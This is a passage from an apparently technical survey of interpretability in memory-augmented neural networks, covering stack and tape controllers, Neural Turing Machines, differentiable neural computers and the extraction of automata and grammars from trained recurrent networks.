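With a stack, the linear controller reached 97.0% during training and 80.3% on the test. But Hao and colleagues report that these networks never popped the stack and seem to have used the top of it as unstructured memory. If their pushes were near full strength, they were effectively simple recurrent networks with two hidden units.

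Such a small memory can do well because the training strings were shallow. The grammar and the reported maximum lengths, 20 symbols in training and 110 in the test, imply that brackets were nested at most four deep in training and up to ten deep in the test. With two types of bracket, there are 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 possible sequences of open brackets up to depth four, and 2,047 up to depth ten. An LSTM with 10 hidden units can distinguish 31 cases. Both versions of the LSTM scored 100% in the training phase, then about 86% on the deeper strings.

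So neither the 97.0% nor the 100% is evidence of a stack algorithm. Scores on longer strings are more informative, but a reader could mistake the 80.3% for the result of a stack algorithm that makes occasional errors, even though the networks had no such algorithm.

### Recognising an unused stack in a record

These cases suggest several things to check in a record:

| Quantity | Stack in use | Stack as ordinary memory |
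|---|---|---|
| Pop strength | High at some steps and low at others, as the task requires | Uniform, or always near zero |
| Push strength | Low when the network needs to uncover an older item | Uniform, often high |
| Vector pushed for a given symbol | Identifies an item to retrieve later | Summarises the string so far |
| Age of the vectors in the reading | Jumps when an older item returns to the top | Stays nearly constant |

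The last row is the most direct check, and an observer can calculate it from the recorded strengths. Let wᵢ be the weight of the vector pushed at step i in the reading at step t. The average age of the reading is

Σᵢ wᵢ(t − i) / Σᵢ wᵢ

On `([])`, a textbook stack uncovers the item for `(` at the third step, two steps after pushing it, so the age rises from 0 to 2. In reversal, the age after k pops is 2k. Pushing at full strength at every step keeps the age at 0, and the uniform strengths of 0.6 and 0.4 keep it at 0.6.

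Stack depth can overstate how much of its memory a network uses. If the network always pushes and never pops, a plot of the depth rises steadily, even though the controller only ever reads the newest vector.

Pushed vectors that depend on the history are also ambiguous evidence of whether a network uses the stack as a stack. In one scheme from the previous section, the controller pushes the enclosing bracket rather than the one it is reading, so the vector for `[` varies with context even though the stack works properly. Parity vectors also depend on the history, but the controller uses each one at the next step and never returns to it. To tell these cases apart, an observer needs to know both what a vector encodes and whether it returns to the top after others have covered it.

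### Why training settles for ordinary memory

Hao and colleagues argue that networks fail to use the stack as a stack because training is gradual. Few training examples require full use of the stack, so a stack strategy brings little immediate benefit. A network can improve its ordinary memory in small steps, but most stack strategies are discrete, so finding one takes considerable luck.

The part of this account about rare examples fits the bracket task better than reversal, because every reversal example requires the network to store the whole string. The LSTM controller's problem with reversal was more likely that the strings were short enough for its recurrent state to hold most of each one.

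The equations of the strength stack also support the point about luck. Suppose a controller pushes with strength 0.9 at every step and hardly ever pops. Its reading consists of 0.9 of the newest vector and 0.1 of the one below, which has a strength of about 0.9. A pop of 0.5 would reduce the lower vector's strength to 0.4, still more than the 0.1 used in the reading. The reading changes only if the pop exceeds 0.8, so below that point it gives the controller no gradient towards popping more.

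The controller has to combine a strong pop with a weak push, because neither change helps much by itself. After `([]`, for example, the network needs to read the item for `(`, but a weak push without a pop exposes the item for `[`, the bracket that has just closed.

Grefenstette and colleagues initially biased their networks against popping to avoid the opposite problem, in which too much popping turns the stack into an extra recurrent layer. At the resulting moderate strengths, reads reach several items deep and the gradient can adjust both pushing and popping. Hao and colleagues don't mention such a bias, so their starting weights may have contributed to their results.

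A network with an LSTM controller can still learn to use the stack. Grefenstette's group trained one to reverse strings of 8 to 64 symbols, drawn from an alphabet of 128. Their best network correctly reversed every test string of 65 to 128 symbols. An eight-layer LSTM without a stack reversed 95% of strings at training length but only 4% of the longer ones, so here too a network could solve most of the training task without a stack. Compared with Hao's group, they used longer strings, a larger alphabet, far more training data and much larger networks, as well as the bias. Any of these differences could explain the different outcome. Suzgun and colleagues later also got near-perfect results on Dyck-2 from stack networks with recurrent controllers.

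Hao and colleagues did not test the rarity explanation by varying how often the stack was necessary. Such a test needs care because changing how often a feature appears usually changes other properties of the data, such as string length. *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this problem with finite automata. It introduces a sampling method that fixes the exact number of times a feature occurs without changing which automata generate the data. With this method, the measured effect of frequency differed from the one that simple correlation suggested, and in one set of experiments it was in the opposite direction.

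Their results on parity also show that more examples don't help every architecture equally. As the number of parity strings grew, a transformer's error levelled off, while an LSTM's fell to about a tenth of the transformer's. A comparable experiment for stacks would vary the number of deeply nested strings while controlling for length.

### Does the loss favour the exact grammar?

Another possibility is that even a perfect optimiser would not find the exact solution, because the loss doesn't favour it. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) tested this on aⁿbⁿ in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*. They built an LSTM by hand that gives the correct probabilities for every n, then compared its loss with that of trained LSTMs of the same size.

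The training strings came from a probabilistic grammar that adds another a with probability 0.7 and otherwise stops. In a sample of 1,000 strings, the longest run of a's was 21. After 21 a's, the next symbol in the training set is always b, although its true probability is 0.3. A network that predicts b with certainty there has a lower training loss than the true grammar. More generally, a network can lower its cross-entropy, the standard loss for predicting symbols, by fitting chance patterns in a finite sample.

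The usual countermeasure is to penalise the weights' absolute values (L1) or squares (L2). But the hand-built network needs large weights, such as 127, to hold the LSTM's gates fully open or shut so that its count stays accurate. Both penalties therefore favoured networks that count less accurately. Among 3,360 training configurations, the network with the best validation loss was correct up to n = 72 and failed at 73.

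Lan and colleagues propose minimising description length instead, the number of bits needed to write down the network plus the number needed to encode the data with its help. They write each weight as a fraction, so 1/10 takes fewer bits than 1117/50,000, even though it is the larger number. The hand-built network scored about 3,920 on this measure, and the best trained one about 5,880. The hand-built network also had the lowest score in the region they searched around it.

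The evidence against the weight penalties is limited. Even at the weakest setting, the L1 penalty raised the hand-built network's total loss to about 250, compared with a cross-entropy of 0.358. A penalty that large will rule out large weights, but a much weaker one might not. The cross-entropy argument is also about probabilities rather than counting, and a network could match the accidental frequencies in the sample and still count perfectly.

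Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, extended the comparison to six languages, including Dyck-2. They started from exact networks and searched for better-scoring ones with a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes and keeps the successful candidates. When the search could change only the weights, the results on Dyck-2 were:

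| Objective | Excess test loss over the optimum |
|---|---|
| Description length | 0.0% |
| Cross-entropy with L1 | 2.8% |
| Cross-entropy with L2 | 11.2% |
| Cross-entropy with only a size limit | 19.5% |

When the search could also change the architecture, minimizing description length produced a much smaller Dyck-2 network with an excess loss of 2.0%. This objective can therefore also sacrifice some accuracy for a shorter description, although Abudy and colleagues say that some of the networks it selected still contain working counters and stacks. The Dyck-2 test covered only strings of up to 10 symbols, so it provides little evidence about deep nesting.

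They also trained exact networks for aⁿbⁿ, aⁿbⁿcⁿ and Dyck-1 by gradient descent. Training moved all of them away from the exact solution, but without a weight penalty the excess loss rose by at most 0.2 percentage points. They could not include Dyck-2 because its exact network uses functions without useful gradients, such as rounding down. Description length also lacks useful gradients, which is why *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (Lan, Geyer and colleagues, 2021) also relied on evolutionary search. That search produced small networks that the group could prove accurate for every input length on aⁿbⁿ and several other languages, but according to Abudy and colleagues it failed on Dyck-2.

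None of these networks had an external stack, and the argument about sampling accidents doesn't apply directly to Hao's results. In reversal, the input determines the correct output, so an exact solution can bring the loss as close to zero as the weights allow. But a network with enough ordinary memory can do the same on short training strings, so the loss on those strings neither penalizes nor favors the stack solution.

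*Patterning* (2026) describes a similar case in transformers that classify strings of round brackets. The training data contain no wrongly nested strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a model can classify every training string correctly either by comparing the two counts or by checking the nesting. In experiments by Li and colleagues, separately trained models learned one rule or the other, depending partly on their random starting weights. Training accuracy can't show which rule a model has learned.

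A better objective may not be enough either. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) constructed a version of description length that gradient descent can minimise, and tested it on parity with transformers. A network with hand-set weights had a description length of about 870 bits and was perfect on longer strings. Training from random weights with the same objective gave a description length of 2.8 million bits and 60.4% accuracy on longer strings, little better than the 56.4% from the usual loss. The general solution scored better on the objective, but the optimiser failed to find it.

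Richer training data can make an ordinary loss sufficient. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) trained small controllers that read and write symbols on an external grid. At every step, the training data gave the symbol an expert program wrote and the direction it moved, but not its internal state. After training with a squared-error loss on 25 examples of binary addition, with numbers of at most three digits, the controllers added numbers of up to 5,000 digits, the longest tested. The group also proved that discrete controllers extracted from the trained networks are exact.

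Hao's networks learned only from correct outputs, so they could store information wherever was easiest to learn. Papazov's controllers had to reproduce each of an expert's writes and moves, so they could not leave the external memory unused. This method requires someone to know a suitable algorithm in advance, and the recorded actions follow the expert's strategy rather than one the network discovered.

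## Tapes and addressable memories

A controller with a stack always reads from the top, so researchers don't need to record where it reads. With a tape or an addressable memory, the controller can access other cells, and the sequence of cells it accesses is part of the algorithm.

Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014), in *Neural Turing Machines*, introduced a network whose memory has N locations, each holding a vector. The controller reads and writes through heads. At every step, a head gives each location a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights sum to one. The read vector is the weighted average of the contents:

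rₜ = Σᵢ wₜ(i) Mₜ(i)

A head's weights over memory locations are mixing weights, like the action probabilities of a superposition stack. The head reads a blend of locations unless all its weight is on one, in which case it reads that location exactly.

### How a head finds its location

The controller steers each head in four steps.

First, it matches by content. It produces a key vector k, compares the key with every location by cosine similarity (the dot product of two vectors divided by their lengths), and turns the similarities into weights with a softmax:

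cₜ(i) = exp(β · sim(k, Mₜ₋₁(i))) / Σⱼ exp(β · sim(k, Mₜ₋₁(j)))

The key strength β sets how sharply the weighting focuses on the best match. Suppose one of 128 locations matches the key perfectly and the others have a similarity of 0. A strength of 5 gives the matching location a weight of 0.54, while a strength of 10 gives it 0.994.

Second, a gate g between 0 and 1 interpolates between the content match and the head's previous weights:

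w′(i) = g · cₜ(i) + (1 − g) · wₜ₋₁(i)

Third, the head shifts. The controller gives a weight s to each allowed move, such as one back, none and one forward, and the weights move accordingly, wrapping round at the ends of the memory:

w″(i) = Σⱼ w′(j) · s(i − j)

Fourth, an exponent γ of at least 1 sharpens the result:

wₜ(i) = w″(i)^γ / Σⱼ w″(j)^γ

Sharpening matters because repeated shifts spread a head's weight across locations. Suppose a head ignores content and at every step moves forward one location with weight 0.9 and stays with weight 0.1. After 20 steps without sharpening, only 0.9²⁰, or 12%, of its weight is on the intended location, and its average position is two locations behind. With γ = 3, the first step leaves 99.9% of the weight on the intended location.

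A write erases and then adds. The controller supplies an erase vector eₜ, with entries between 0 and 1, and an add vector aₜ:

Mₜ(i) = Mₜ₋₁(i) ∘ (1 − wₜ(i) eₜ) + wₜ(i) aₜ

where ∘ multiplies entry by entry. If a location holds 0.8 and the head writes 0.3 there with a weight of 0.9 and full erasure, the location ends up with 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.35.

The main record is two grids, one of read weights and one of write weights, with a column for each step and a row for each location. With 128 locations and one head of each kind, that is 256 numbers per step, compared with three action probabilities for a stack. The grids show which locations the heads accessed but not how they were selected, since a content match and a shift can lead to the same location. A full record also needs the keys, gates and shift weights.

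### Copying a sequence

Graves and colleagues trained the network to copy sequences of 1 to 20 random eight-bit vectors. A delimiter followed the last vector, and the network then had to reproduce the sequence without further input.

In the run that Graves and colleagues plotted, the write head put nearly all its weight on one location at a time and moved forward one location for each vector. During output, the read head visited the same locations in the same order, and the vectors it read matched those the network had added. From this, they inferred an algorithm in which the network writes each vector and moves forward one location, returns to the start at the delimiter, and then repeatedly reads a vector, outputs it and moves forward.

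Results on longer sequences support this account. The network could still copy sequences much longer than 20 vectors, while an LSTM's copies quickly degraded beyond that length. The network's limit was set by its memory, which had 128 locations. Past that point, the head wrapped round and overwrote earlier vectors. On a sequence of 120, the network output one vector twice, and every later vector came one place late. A read head that failed to advance for one step would cause this error.

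The return to the start is less certain than the rest. Graves and colleagues attribute it to content matching, but the task doesn't require a jump. *Parallelizable Neural Turing Machines* (Faria and Candido Junior, 2026) describes a variant without content matching, whose heads move by at most one location per step. At up to three times the training length, its best runs were perfect on all six of the paper's tasks, including writing a string out twice. In such a network, the read head can stay at the first location while the write head moves ahead, then follow it.

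A clean plot of a successful run may not be typical. Faria and Candido Junior trained ten networks per task, and only 35% of runs with the standard design and 55% of runs with the variant generalised perfectly.

### What the head positions left out

On a harder task, the read weights alone suggested the wrong algorithm. The network saw a list of items, each made of three vectors, then saw one of them again and had to output the item that followed it in the list. In the plotted run, the read head seemed to jump straight to the answer.

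Graves and colleagues then noticed that the network also wrote a vector at every delimiter between items. After the query, the head matched one of these vectors by content and shifted by one. They concluded that the network stores a compressed version of each item at the delimiter, recomputes that version for the query, finds the match, and steps forward to the next item. Looking only at the locations that held the answer would not have revealed this lookup.

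"Neural Turing Machines" (Graves et al., 2014) trained a network to take 20 vectors with random priorities and output the 16 with the highest priorities in order. Graves et al. chose 16 to see whether the network would use a heap, a tree-shaped structure from textbook sorting algorithms. Instead, it seemed to use each vector's priority to choose where to write it, then read the locations in order. To test this interpretation, they fitted a linear function of priority to the observed write locations, and it matched them closely.

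The linear rule can't be the whole algorithm, though. If it spread priorities evenly over all 128 locations, at least two of the 20 vectors would share a location in about 79% of sequences. The network must either handle these collisions or make mistakes on them.

### The Tape-RNN duplicates a string

The Tape-RNN of Delétang and colleagues has the same kind of controller as their Stack-RNN, but with a tape and five moves:

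| Move | Writes to the current cell? | Then goes |
|---|---|---|
| Write-left | Yes | one cell left |
| Write-right | Yes | one cell right |
| Write-stay | Yes | nowhere |
| Jump-left | No | ℓ cells left |
| Jump-right | No | ℓ cells right |

Here ℓ is the length of the input, and a softmax again gives every move some weight. The network scored 100% on duplicating a string, while the Stack-RNN scored 52.8%, close to chance.

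The group plotted a run on the string `aaba`. After the input, the network received eight symbols that gave it time to compute, then eight more during which it wrote the answer.

| Phase | Moves | Interpretation by Delétang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Up to step 5 | write-left | writes to memory |
| Step 6 | jump-right mixed with write-stay | duplicates the string in memory |
| Step 7 | jump-right | returns to the initial position |
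| Until the output begins | write-stay | idles |
| Output | write-left | outputs the result |

They call the Tape-RNN's mechanisms "less interpretable" than those of the plain network and the Stack-RNN, but they think this run indicates that it follows the right algorithm.

Step 6 is the hardest to match to a textbook machine, which would copy the symbols one at a time. The mixture of moves could copy the whole string at once if the moves shift the tape past a fixed head, as in the Baby-NTM, which inspired this design. Giving half the weight to the jump and half to staying would average the tape with a copy of itself shifted by ℓ cells. Because the string is ℓ cells long, the two copies would lie side by side, each at half strength. Rounding the weights to a single move would remove one copy and break the algorithm. A mixture of actions can therefore be part of the algorithm rather than uncertainty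 about which action to take.

The available moves also affect what the record means. The network can't step to a neighbouring cell without writing, so its writes during the output may not store anything useful. The design also supplies the jump length, so the network never has to work out how far away the start of the string is, whereas a Turing machine would need a marker or a count to find it.

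### A stack or a counter?

In *Learning Operations on a Stack with Neural Turing Machines*, Deleu and Dureau (2016) trained a neural Turing machine to recognise Dyck-1, using strings of fewer than 12 brackets. The invalid strings had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so the network had to detect an unmatched closing bracket rather than just compare totals.

In the plotted runs, the read head moved one way at each opening bracket and back at each closing one. Deleu and Dureau concluded that it was emulating a stack. But a counter also goes up and down with nesting depth, and Suzgun and colleagues, discussing this experiment, point out that counting is enough for Dyck-1.

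The network's writes suggest that it was counting rather than using a stack. A stack stores an item at each level, but this network barely wrote anything. The head's position encoded the depth, and the cells held almost no information about individual brackets. On Dyck-2, the head would be in the same place after `([` and `[(`, so the network would have to write something different for each kind of bracket. Training the same design on Dyck-2 would therefore test the stack interpretation much better.

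Even the counter account is incomplete. The controller had no recurrent state and received only what the head read, so it could detect a depth of zero only if the head read something different at the starting location than at neighbouring ones. The network also kept rejecting a string after an unmatched closing bracket, even if later brackets brought the depth back to zero. A record of the unmatched bracket had to persist in the cells or the head weights, but Deleu and Dureau don't identify which.

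Performance began to drop at lengths of about 240 and the memory had 128 locations, so they also suggest that the head ran out of locations on long strings. This explanation is doubtful if the head moves one location per bracket, because a valid string of 240 brackets can be at most 120 deep, and a random one reaches a maximum depth of about 18 on average. Gradual blurring of the head weights is a more likely cause.

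### Records of usage and order

Graves, Wayne and colleagues (2016) introduced the differentiable neural computer in *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory* as a successor to the neural Turing machine. The new model keeps content matching, drops the shifts between neighbouring locations, and adds two records.

The first is a usage value for every location, from 0 for free to 1 for full. If u is the old usage and w is the weight of the latest write to that location, the new usage is

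u′ = (u + w − uw) · ψ

where ψ is 1 unless a read head has just read the location and the controller has marked it as free to reuse. A write of weight 0.8 raises a usage of 0.5 to 0.9. If a head then reads the location with full weight and the controller sets the free gate to 0.9, ψ is 0.1 and the usage falls to 0.09. When the controller wants a new location, the allocation mechanism favours the least used.

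The second record is a matrix of temporal links. Its entry L(i, j) approaches 1 when the network writes to location j and then goes straight on to location i:

Lₜ(i, j) = (1 − wₜ(i) − wₜ(j)) · Lₜ₋₁(i, j) + wₜ(i) · pₜ₋₁(j)

Here wₜ contains the write weights, and pₜ₋₁(j) measures the degree to which location j was the last one written to before this step. After sharp writes to locations 7, 3 and 12, in that order, the links run from 7 to 3 and from 3 to 12. A read head on location 7 can follow them forwards even though the locations aren't neighbours. At each step, the controller sets how much each read head follows the links forwards, follows them backwards, or matches by content.

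These quantities can show how a head reached a location, which the neural Turing machine's weights do not show. Graves and colleagues gave a trained network part of the London Underground map as a list of connections, such as "Oxford Circus to Tottenham Court Road, Central line". The network wrote each connection to a separate location, then had to follow a route given a starting station and a list of lines. As the network answered, one read head followed the temporal links through the instructions, and the other looked up connections by content matching.

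To find out what the second head's key encoded, the group trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to recover connections from 40,000 written vectors. The classifier decoded a station and a line but no destination from the key, and the complete connection from the location the head found. The keys, read modes and contents all fit the same account. The network followed seven-step routes on this map with 98.8% accuracy.

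### Did the network store a plan?

The group also used a decoder to argue that the network plans ahead. In a block puzzle, the network received several goals, each a list of constraints such as "block 6 below block 2". It then received a cue for one goal and began to move the blocks.

For each of 800 episodes, Graves and colleagues found the memory locations that the read heads used at the cue and averaged their contents from when the network last wrote to them. A logistic regression on this average predicted the first move with 89% accuracy on held-out episodes, compared with 17% for guessing from move frequencies. Because the writes came up to about 60 steps before the first move, they concluded that the network had stored its decision before acting.

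The result is good evidence that the memory held information about the first move, but weaker evidence that it held a decision, because beating the 17% baseline rules out little more than guessing among the seven possible moves. The network received the board as input while the goals arrived. If it stored the constraints and some information about the board, a likely first move might have been decodable from those alone. Logistic regression can't do much planning, which limits this possibility. A decoder trained directly on the constraints and the board would still have been a more informative comparison.

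The network also had not yet received the cue naming the goal, so a stored decision would have to include a first move for every possible goal. Editing the stored vectors and checking whether the move changed would show whether the controller used this information.

*Grid or Nodes?* (2026) illustrates how much the choice of decoder can matter. It examines a model that keeps a grid-shaped memory of a partly visible scene. A decoder that read one cell at a time found 66.1% of the hidden blocks, while one that also combined neighbouring cells found 88.6%. For visible blocks, the two scored 95.7% and 96.5%. The paper concludes that the stronger decoder computed part of the answer itself for some hidden blocks.

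### Slots in recent networks

Newer networks with addressable memory produce similar records. *ELMUR* (2025) adds memory slots to a transformer for long decision-making tasks. In a task that requires remembering a colour, its plots show the model writing the colour sharply to one of three slots, then reading from that slot repeatedly. Some of the 16 attention heads did almost nothing. Across runs, the vectors for a given colour looked similar whichever slot held them, so the slot's number had no fixed meaning.

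*Fast-weight Product Key Memory* (2026) traces the slots a language model retrieves back to the tokens stored there. When the model had to recall a six-digit passkey from a long text, most of the top eight slots at each step held the correct next token. This shows that the memory made the answer available, although other parts of the model might also have supplied it. This tracing is also somewhat relevant to ordinary transformers, since *Transformers are Stateless Differentiable Neural Computers* (2026) argues that attention is a content-based read head without learned writes.

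### Why free addressing fits more algorithms

On a stack, the actions determine where every item goes, so an observer can compare them directly with a pushdown automaton's. In a memory with free addressing, the observer must first work out what each location is used for. Twenty items can be placed in 128 locations in about 3 × 10⁴¹ ways, and if the network finds items by matching their content, all of these arrangements can support the same computation. The design in *Write What Matters* (2026) makes this freedom explicit, since training decides where facts go and a query can read every slot.

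Relabelling the locations can remove some of this ambiguity. Graves and colleagues sorted the locations in their Underground plot by when they were written, which made the sequence visible. But relabelling doesn't show whether a head reached a location by content or by shift, or whether an extra vector is a leftover or an index to something else. An observer who can choose the labels and explain away unmatched writes can make more than one algorithm fit the same run.

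Restricting the addressing makes the match much closer. In *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*, He and Wu (2026) trained controllers that move pointers around a cycle of positions. At each step, a controller can move a pointer by at most two positions or return it to zero. A lookup returns the latest item stored at a matching position, and the controller is never given the position itself. In every trained reversal network, a pointer moved forward during the input and backward during the output. In every duplication network, a pointer returned to zero and moved forward again.

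The reversal algorithm makes a precise prediction about failure. If the cycle has L positions and a random binary string has n symbols, with n greater than L, the first L answers should be correct and the rest right half the time. The expected accuracy is therefore

(L + ½(n − L)) / n

or 80% for a string of 100 symbols and a cycle of 60. He and Wu changed the length of the cycle after training, and the measured accuracy differed from the prediction by at most 0.27 percentage points on average. When they left the pointer positions blurred during testing, accuracy at length 500 fell to between 48% and 71% on the tasks that needed the memory.

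## Extracting an explicit automaton or grammar

He and Wu's account of the reversal algorithm was precise enough to predict how often a network would fail. Extraction is meant to reach that precision with a fixed procedure that turns a trained network into a list of states and rules. Unlike a recorded run, which covers one string, a complete list of rules covers strings of every length.

In *The Neural Network Pushdown Automaton* (1993), Sun, Giles and colleagues gave an early procedure of this kind for a network with a stack. The technical report, which went online in 2017, describes the design that inspired Grefenstette's strength stack.

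### Symbols with continuous lengths

At each step, the controller sets a single action number A between −1 and 1. If A is positive, the stack pushes the current input symbol with length A. If A is negative, the stack removes a length of |A| from the top. If A is very close to zero, nothing happens. The stack can push only the current input symbol, so it holds copies of input symbols that an observer can read directly.

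As in the strength stack, the reading covers a total length of 1 from the top. Here it gives the amount of each symbol. In an example from the report, the stack holds four symbols and the controller then pops with strength 0.86:

| Symbol, bottom to top | Length before | Length after |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| a | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| b | 0.7 | 0.24 |
| a | 0.4 | 0 |
| Reading | 0.4 of a, 0.6 of b | 0.52 of a, 0.24 of b |

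The pop removes the top a and 0.46 of the b below it. What remains has a total length of 0.76, so the second reading falls short of 1. Sun and colleagues interpret lengths as probabilities, so the missing 0.24 is the probability of finding the stack empty.

Reading to a fixed depth keeps the gradient usable. If the network read only the top symbol, a piece of `a` with length 0.001 on top of `b` would change the reading from `b` to `a`, and a tiny change in a weight could add or remove that piece.

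In the fullest version of the controller, each state unit multiplies the previous state, the reading and the input together:

Sᵢ(t+1) = g(Σ Wᵢⱼₖₗ Sⱼ(t) Rₖ(t) Iₗ(t) + θᵢ)

Here S holds the state units, R the reading and I the input symbol. W and θ are learned, and g squashes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. A similar formula produces the action. Suppose S, R and I each have one entry equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. Then only one product in the sum is non-zero, and the weight Wᵢⱼₖₗ acts as a rule of a pushdown automaton, which moves from state j to state i when k is on top of the stack and l is the input. Trained networks seldom have states with a single 1 and the rest 0, so they need an extraction procedure.

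### From a trained network to a diagram

The procedure starts by rounding the actions. An action above 0.5 becomes a full push, one below −0.5 becomes a full pop, and anything in between becomes a no-op. Sun and colleagues report that the results were not sensitive to the exact threshold.

The experimenters next make the hidden states discrete. They run the network on all the strings it classified correctly, collect the hidden states it passed through, and group them by k-means clustering, which places K centres so that each point is near one of them. They then replace every hidden state with the nearest centre. If the state units are already close to 0 or 1, rounding each unit separately works too.

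Sun and colleagues choose K by minimising the average distance from a state to its centre. This criterion can't determine K alone, because adding centres always allows a smaller distance. In practice, they also test the rounded network and divide the states more finely if it makes mistakes, so the correct answers influence how many states the machine has.

A tree search then finds the rules. It begins with the start state and an empty stack, feeds in each possible input symbol, and records the action, the next state and the next stack reading. It repeats this for each new combination of state and reading until no new ones appear. A pop uncovers a symbol that isn't part of the combination, so the same combination can lead to different readings depending on what lies further down the stack. A complete search has to try all the possibilities.

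Finally, the experimenters merge redundant states. They treat each combination of input, reading and action as a single input symbol. The diagram then has the form of a finite automaton, so the standard minimisation method applies.

### Brackets and 1ⁿ0ⁿ

Sun and colleagues trained a network with three state units to recognize balanced brackets of one kind, using all 30 strings of up to four symbols and 20 longer strings of up to eight. The trained network correctly classified every string of up to 20 symbols but failed on longer ones because small errors in the stack lengths accumulated.

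They then rounded each state unit to one of five values and tested random strings of 50 to 100 symbols. The rounded machine correctly classified every string that the original network had misclassified. If they drew the strings uniformly, this test is weaker than it sounds, because almost all the strings would be ones to reject. Only about 0.4% of random strings of 50 brackets are balanced, and the share falls with length.

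The diagram is better evidence. It has a start state, two states that check the stack at the end of the string, and one other state, in which the machine pushes on every opening bracket and pops on every closing one. The stack height therefore equals the nesting depth for strings of any length, so no further testing is needed.

The language 1ⁿ0ⁿ, which is aⁿbⁿ with different symbols, took more work. The first training set had only 27 strings, with short valid ones repeated to balance the invalid ones. After training, the network misclassified six strings of up to eight symbols. Sun and colleagues added these to the training set, trained again, looked for errors on slightly longer strings, and repeated this cycle five times. The final network correctly classified all 2,097,150 strings of up to 20 symbols. This result is meaningful because the network accepted all ten valid strings, whereas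 a network that rejected every string would still have been 99.9995% accurate.

When its five state units were rounded to 0 or 1, this network moved among six states. Merging reduced these to four, while a textbook machine needs only two.

### Palindromes with a marker

The third language is marked reversal, with strings such as `abcba`, where c is the marker. If a symbol after the marker doesn't match the top of the stack, the textbook machine enters a trap state that it can never leave.

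The kind of network that had learned the other two languages failed on this one, even with hints. When the machine reads an a with an a on top of the stack, it has to push before the marker but pop after it. If the hidden states are untidy, a single weighted sum may not be able to separate the two cases. Sun and colleagues therefore gave the action a separate weight for each of the 16 on-off combinations of the four state units. During training, they also required the last state unit to switch to 0 once a string could no longer become valid, a signal that requires prior knowledge of the language.

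The trained network made four mistakes on the 29,523 strings of up to nine symbols. One was rejecting `ababcbaba`. It pushed the first four symbols almost perfectly, and then this happened:

| Symbol read | Action | Stack afterwards, bottom to top |
|---|---|---|
| c | 0.081 | a 1.000, b 0.972, a 0.994, b 0.993, c 0.081 |
| b | −0.998 | a 1.000, b 0.972, a 0.994, b 0.076 |
| a | −0.821 | a 1.000, b 0.972, a 0.249 |
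| b | −0.867 | a 1.000, b 0.353 |
| a | −0.276 | a 1.000, b 0.078 |

The network pushes a small amount of the marker, which should never be on the stack. The next pop removes the marker but leaves some of the b behind. Each leftover makes the next reading more mixed, which weakens the next pop. By the last step, the controller reads a mixture of 0.65 a and 0.35 b and hardly pops at all.

Rounding this record afterwards would not repair it, because −0.276 would round to 0, a no-op. The extracted machine instead rounds its states and action weights at every step, before the error can affect the next reading. It classified all 21,523,359 strings of up to 15 symbols correctly.

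The diagram reduced to seven states, while the textbook machine needs three, including the trap. Before the marker, the extracted machine moves among four states that depend on the last symbol. Two of these states also occur just after the marker. The machine enters one of them either after pushing a b, which leaves b on top of the stack, or when the marker follows an a, which leaves a on top. Only the state and the top of the stack together determine whether the marker has come. Clustering the hidden states alone would give both situations the same label.

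The rounded network could leave its trap states, and the invalid string `bbcbabacabab` ended in an ordinary state. Sun and colleagues stopped every run at the first trap state, both in the large test and in the diagram. They drew the trap as inescapable because they knew it should be, not because the network behaved that way.

### When the machine is better than the network

The extracted machine makes fewer mistakes than the network, which is useful to someone who wants a correct recogniser. As an explanation of the network, however, it is wrong wherever the two disagree, as on `ababcbaba`, which the machine accepts and the network rejects.

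A more defensible claim is that the network runs the machine's algorithm with small errors that build up. This fits the run above, where the pushes and pops come in the right order and the failure has a visible cause. It also explains why the network processes short strings correctly. But the explanation then has to include the errors, and the diagram shows only the machine. Predicting the string length at which the network starts to fail requires the unrounded values.

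The claim also depends on the partial actions being errors. In Joulin and Mikolov's network for aⁿbᵐcⁿ⁺ᵐ they probably were, since rounding them made the network perfect. The Tape-RNN's copying run seems to be an exception, because its mixed moves were part of the algorithm. A loss of accuracy after rounding is a useful warning, but a gain doesn't guarantee that the machine matches the network in other respects.

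The extraction procedure also favours a correct result, because it collects hidden states only from strings that the network got right and refines the rounding if the machine errs. A sceptic could argue that an experimenter who keeps adjusting will eventually find some machine for the target language. The leaking traps support this objection, but the palindrome machine counts against it, because nobody looking for the textbook answer would have invented its novel arrangement of states. Reporting separately how often the machine agrees with the network on strings that the network gets wrong would help.

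### Grammar rules from a growing sequence of automata

An ordinary recurrent network has no stack to inspect, but an experimenter can still test which strings it accepts. The L* algorithm, which Dana Angluin published in 1987, learns a finite automaton by making two kinds of query to a teacher. A membership query asks whether a string belongs to the language. L* treats two prefixes as the same state if they get the same answer with every ending tried so far. Once its table of answers is consistent, L* proposes an automaton and makes an equivalence query, which asks whether the automaton is correct. The teacher either agrees or supplies a string on which the automaton is wrong, in which case the cycle repeats.

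Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, used a trained network as the teacher, since it can answer membership queries directly. To answer equivalence queries, which ask whether a proposed automaton is correct, they compared the automaton with a coarse division of the network's hidden states and refined the division whenever the two conflicted. On a bracket language, this method found counterexamples that random sampling missed. The resulting automata were nearly right, but could not be fully right because no finite automaton can handle unlimited nesting.

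The intermediate proposals turn out to be informative, however. Yellin and Weiss (2021), in *Synthesizing Context-free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks*, treat them as a sequence of approximations and look for a rule that turns each one into the next. For aⁿbⁿ, the ideal sequence is:

| Automaton | Strings accepted | States, without the reject state |
|---|---|---|
| First | `ab` | 3 |
| Second | `ab`, `aabb` | 5 |
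| Third | `ab`, `aabb`, `aaabbb` | 7 |

The first automaton is a path that reads a and then b. The second has another such path attached at the state between the a and the b, and the third has one attached in the middle of that. The algorithm finds the new states at each step, identifies the fragment they form, and notes where it was attached. Here it infers that an `ab` can always go between the a and the b of an earlier `ab`. Written as a grammar, this amounts to

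P → ab | aPb

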